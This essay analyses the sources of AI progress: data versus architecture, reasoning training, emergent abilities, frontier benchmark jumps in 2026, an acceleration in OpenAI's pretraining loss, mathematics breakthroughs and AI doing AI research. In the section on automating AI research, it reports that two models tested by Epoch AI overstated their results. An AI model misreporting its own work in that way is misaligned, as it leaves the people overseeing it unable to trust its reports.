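Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure the value of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026, compares the value of better data with that of better model designs. It combines model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tests the trained models on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

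At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give about 44-fold, but the measured gain from using both was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the separate tests implied.

The data gain came from a series of better text collections, each with its own methods for choosing and cleaning web pages. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many modest improvements better than the Transformer does. But all the designs in the experiment were Transformers, and the models were too small to show the full benefit of designs that help mostly at large scale.

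Data improvements can also lose value as models grow. Bad text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from a huge collection of mixed quality. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when computation is scarce, but that not filtering at all works best when there is enough computation. The 12-fold gain may therefore be much smaller for leading models.

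### Training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much this kind of training improved models.

Ho and Arden Berg, who wrote it, fitted a curve relating the training computation of OpenAI's ordinary models to their test scores. They used the curve to estimate how much computation GPT-4o, probably o1's predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests in science and mathematics, the gain was around 10-fold, with estimates ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold. The reasoning training probably added less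 than 20 per cent to the training cost.

However, some of this gain comes from using more compute when the model is run. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each would account for a roughly threefold gain. With longer thinking switched on, the newer model produced 10 to 20 times as much text per answer.

Epoch AI thought reasoning might be a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on these tests. Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate for the Transformer seems to contradict this, but it applies to text prediction in much larger models than they trained. We can't rank the two advances without testing both on the same tasks at the same scale. A 10-fold gain equals only about two and a half years of progress at the average rate from 2012 to 2023, so it would not count as a discontinuity.

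The gains from reasoning training may depend on scale too. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reward the solution. The same method would be useless for a small model that succeeds once in a million attempts, but effective for a large one that succeeds once in ten. Forethought thinks strong dependence on scale is likely, but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

Most of the tests had short answers that a computer could check, and this training works best on such questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and the gains in creative writing were small. The estimate also covers only the first reasoning models, so it doesn't measure what companies have gained from reinforcement learning since mid-2025.

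### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would be able to do.

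Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see almost no ability and then a sudden rise, even though the share of correct digits has risen steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that any pass mark can make a smoothly rising score look like a jump.

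But scoring doesn't explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in very small models.

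*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models get steadily better at learning from examples in their instructions. This one improvement could make many abilities seem to appear at once. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as disputed. The evidence suggests that many of the jumps come from how the models are scored, and a few from real changes in the models.

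A real threshold can still be predictable. Researchers have given smaller models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it will appear in larger ones. A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter to users. Someone who needs the exact answer to a sum gets little benefit from a model that usually gets eight of its digits right.

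Neither kind of jump requires a big innovation. If a model gains an ability because its developer made it larger, that increase may be one more step in a steady series, like layer 57 of Fermi's reactor.

### Who benefits from a big idea?

Google published the Transformer and the whole field adopted it, so its inventors gained no lasting lead in methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for methods that companies had kept secret by comparing the test scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, accounting for each model's training computation, release date and developer.

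Methods that spread across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, while the computation used to make the best model grew about 5,000-fold. Computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold, but mainly in how well they made small models. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same company, so much of the variation did not come from a lasting company advantage.

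This is good evidence that secret methods did not determine who led in those years. It is weaker evidence about the value of big ideas, because a regression like this attributes any gain that grows with scale to computation, even though the 5,000-fold increase in computation would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

A secret idea of this kind might not stay exclusive for long. Forethought argues that such ideas become easier to find as computation grows, because even a clumsy version beats the old method by a wide margin. If the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a badly built one might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM. But the labs with the most computation would see that advantage first and gain the most from it.

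This also affects Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could improve rapidly by redesigning itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI systems doing AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

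If past efficiency gains came largely from using more computation, a system with fixed hardware would improve more slowly than the historical rate. For this reason, Epoch AI considers runaway software improvement less likely, though still possible. Forethought points out that the opposite could also be true, because larger computers may make it possible to find powerful methods that show no benefit at today's scale.

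## Jumps at the frontier in 2025 and 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many tests. The previous record, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain takes 4.3 months. Fable 5.2 came about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so it was roughly two months ahead of the trend.

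AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend. The record has been rising by 14 points a year, so a model would have to beat it by more than 140 points to qualify. At that rate, the record has risen by only about 30 points since September 2024.

The size of a point depends on how Epoch combines the tests, so five points near 170 may not represent the same gain in ability as five points near 130. The choice of tests matters too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that it contains more programming tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's version.

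### One jump or faster progress?

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that three of four measures of AI ability had started rising faster around when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on programming tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not been training their models for such conditions.

The record can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and then caught up. Each company sped up once, so the rate of progress at the frontier did not double twice. On this account, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

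METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion after studying Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

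A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace of progress before and after, could explain the results of its released models alone. Mowshowitz says the unreleased models rule this out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the faster pace.

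METR's best-known measure has a similar problem. Its "time horizon" is the length of programming task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between the first two models, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. At that rate, it would have reached 12 hours about six weeks later than it did.

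METR's error range for Opus 4.6, however, runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model could have been anywhere from three months behind the trend to ten months ahead of it. METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do, so it could not put a firm upper limit on the model's ability.

Mythos later reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, which caused alarm online. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader Epoch index, and that the time horizon covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. Mythos also seemed to be a leap forward in hacking. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What I learned this week*, thought this was probably due more to how cyberattacks work than to an unusual rise in intelligence. Earlier models could find single flaws in a program, while Mythos could link five flaws into one attack. Steady improvement at each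 step can look like a sudden gain when every step has to succeed, as with sums in which every digit has to be right.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that companies usually keep secret, on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of its models on a sample of the company's own computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent.

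Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would be ten years ahead of its earlier trend by about October 2027, even if no single model had made a large jump.

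This is surprising because the usual scaling curves predict the opposite. On those curves, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. If computation grows steadily, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly, unless developers also find better methods or data.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a backlog of research ideas could explain most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs and then applied two years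 of ideas on much bigger computers, loss would fall quickly even without help from AI.

Independent evidence supports the claim that OpenAI had delayed. The news site Transformer reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI explains that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reasoning training was a way to improve models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the growth in pretraining to resume with GPT-6.

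A backlog makes the sevenfold figure a misleading guide to the future, because the figure compares the recent rate with an unusually slow one. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that. Progress could also slow again once OpenAI has used up the saved ideas and spare computing power.

The shape of the curve may partly reflect how it was measured. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall.

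Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also includes Anthropic's own loss curve. The table uses Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

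| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's models improved a great deal from 2023 to 2025, but someone who followed only the loss would have seen a stall in those years and a surge afterward.

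The move to reasoning models was probably a bigger jump than Fable 5.2. On the same index, o1 scored 9.5 points more than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which came out at about the same time. If the best score had been rising by 7 points a year before reasoning models, which is half the later rate, the gap was worth about 16 months of progress. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from Epoch's index to scores from Anthropic's, but it is far below ten years.

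### Mathematics

Mathematics is the closest recent parallel to Go. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, according to a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Percentage scores exaggerate how sudden this was. The odds of solving a problem rose roughly 770-fold in fourteen months, from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1. If they had grown at a constant 60 per cent a month, the score would still have climbed from 20 to 80 per cent in only six months. We can't tell from the first and last scores alone whether the growth was that steady.

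OpenAI's results on unsolved problems look more like a jump. Its researchers had been testing their models on such problems for over a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once they upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, and that solutions then appeared one after another in a single chat thread. gw guesses that the same model, or a closely related one, found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

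Yet the typical probability of the correct token is 45 per cent at a loss of 0.80, only two points lower than at 0.76. The solutions may have arrived suddenly because a proof either works or doesn't, so a model can get steadily better at mathematics for years before it solves a problem that people couldn't. Similarly, an aeroplane needed a certain range before it could cross the Atlantic. Better reasoning training, which the loss doesn't measure, may also have contributed. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the breakthrough.

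Forecasters who knew the loss in advance would still have been surprised by the abilities that came with it. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That helps Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Christiano, because a smooth trend in loss is of limited use for preparation if people don't know which abilities will come with it.

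The mathematics case is also better evidence than a second Go program would be, because it involves a different company and a different kind of system. It also fits badly with Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo, that hardly anybody had been working on the problem, because Google and OpenAI were both already training models to reason about mathematics in 2025. But in both cases a computer can check the result, which is an important similarity.

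### Will AI research be next?

Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says people in the field have often missed simple insights for years. Chinchilla, for example, corrected a two-year-old mistake.

Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of the progress in mathematics.

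Direct tests are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it.

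Another test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had made training 33 times faster. That is an average of 4.4 per cent each, so about 16 average improvements double the speed. Dozens of separate changes can therefore produce a large gain, as Hanson would expect, though the average doesn't show how unequal the improvements were.

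METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain takes people about $2,500 worth of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record that people had already refined 78 times. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the contest's organizer thought many of the models' ideas were unoriginal. These models are older than the ones that solved the famous mathematical problems. But the test may overstate their ability, because METR (2026) warns that agents could do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly refined methods at leading companies.

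AI is contributing more to everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures show AI doing much worse at real work than test-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

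Checkable answers explain only part of the difference, because AI research has them too. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. But checking a formal proof takes little computation, while a proper test of a method for large models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Small experiments are a poor substitute when the benefit of an idea depends on scale, as the Transformer's did. So I expect AI to speed up research first where a small experiment gives a reliable answer, and later where a full training run is needed.

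Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, still gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the same debate, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

### How long do leads last?

Fable 5.2 was alone at the top of the index for about a week. By 17 November Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level on this combined measure. But Fable 5.2 had a sizeable lead on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which its staff graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on those tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

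Microsoft is the only other company whose loss we can compare directly with OpenAI's, because it used the same test sample and divided text the same way. According to Mowshowitz, it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's loss. Going from 0.819 to 0.76 would take about four and a half months at OpenAI's 2026 pace, but 2.7 years at the pace before February. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also some months behind the leaders.

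Public releases can understate a lead, because companies use their best models privately first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead". At 14 index points a year, four months of progress is 4.7 points, nearly as much as Fable 5.2's margin over the previous record.

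OpenAI kept the idea behind reasoning models to itself for longer. Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first convincing results came in mid-2023, more than a year before the company released o1. Rivals nearly matched o1 within months of its release. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 140 on Anthropic's index, 2.5 points below o1.

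Copying helps keep leads short. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Patel calculates that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million at list price, though he doesn't know whether that would capture most of its ability. Companies try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, but they can't easily hide what an agent does on a customer's own computer.

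A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. The trend in METR's study of Anthropic was about 29 points a year, and at that rate a four-month lead is nearly 10 points instead of 4.7. If AI speeds up research further, the leading company could pull away in ability even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Distillation would do less to stop this if the leader kept its best model for its own research and never sold access to it.
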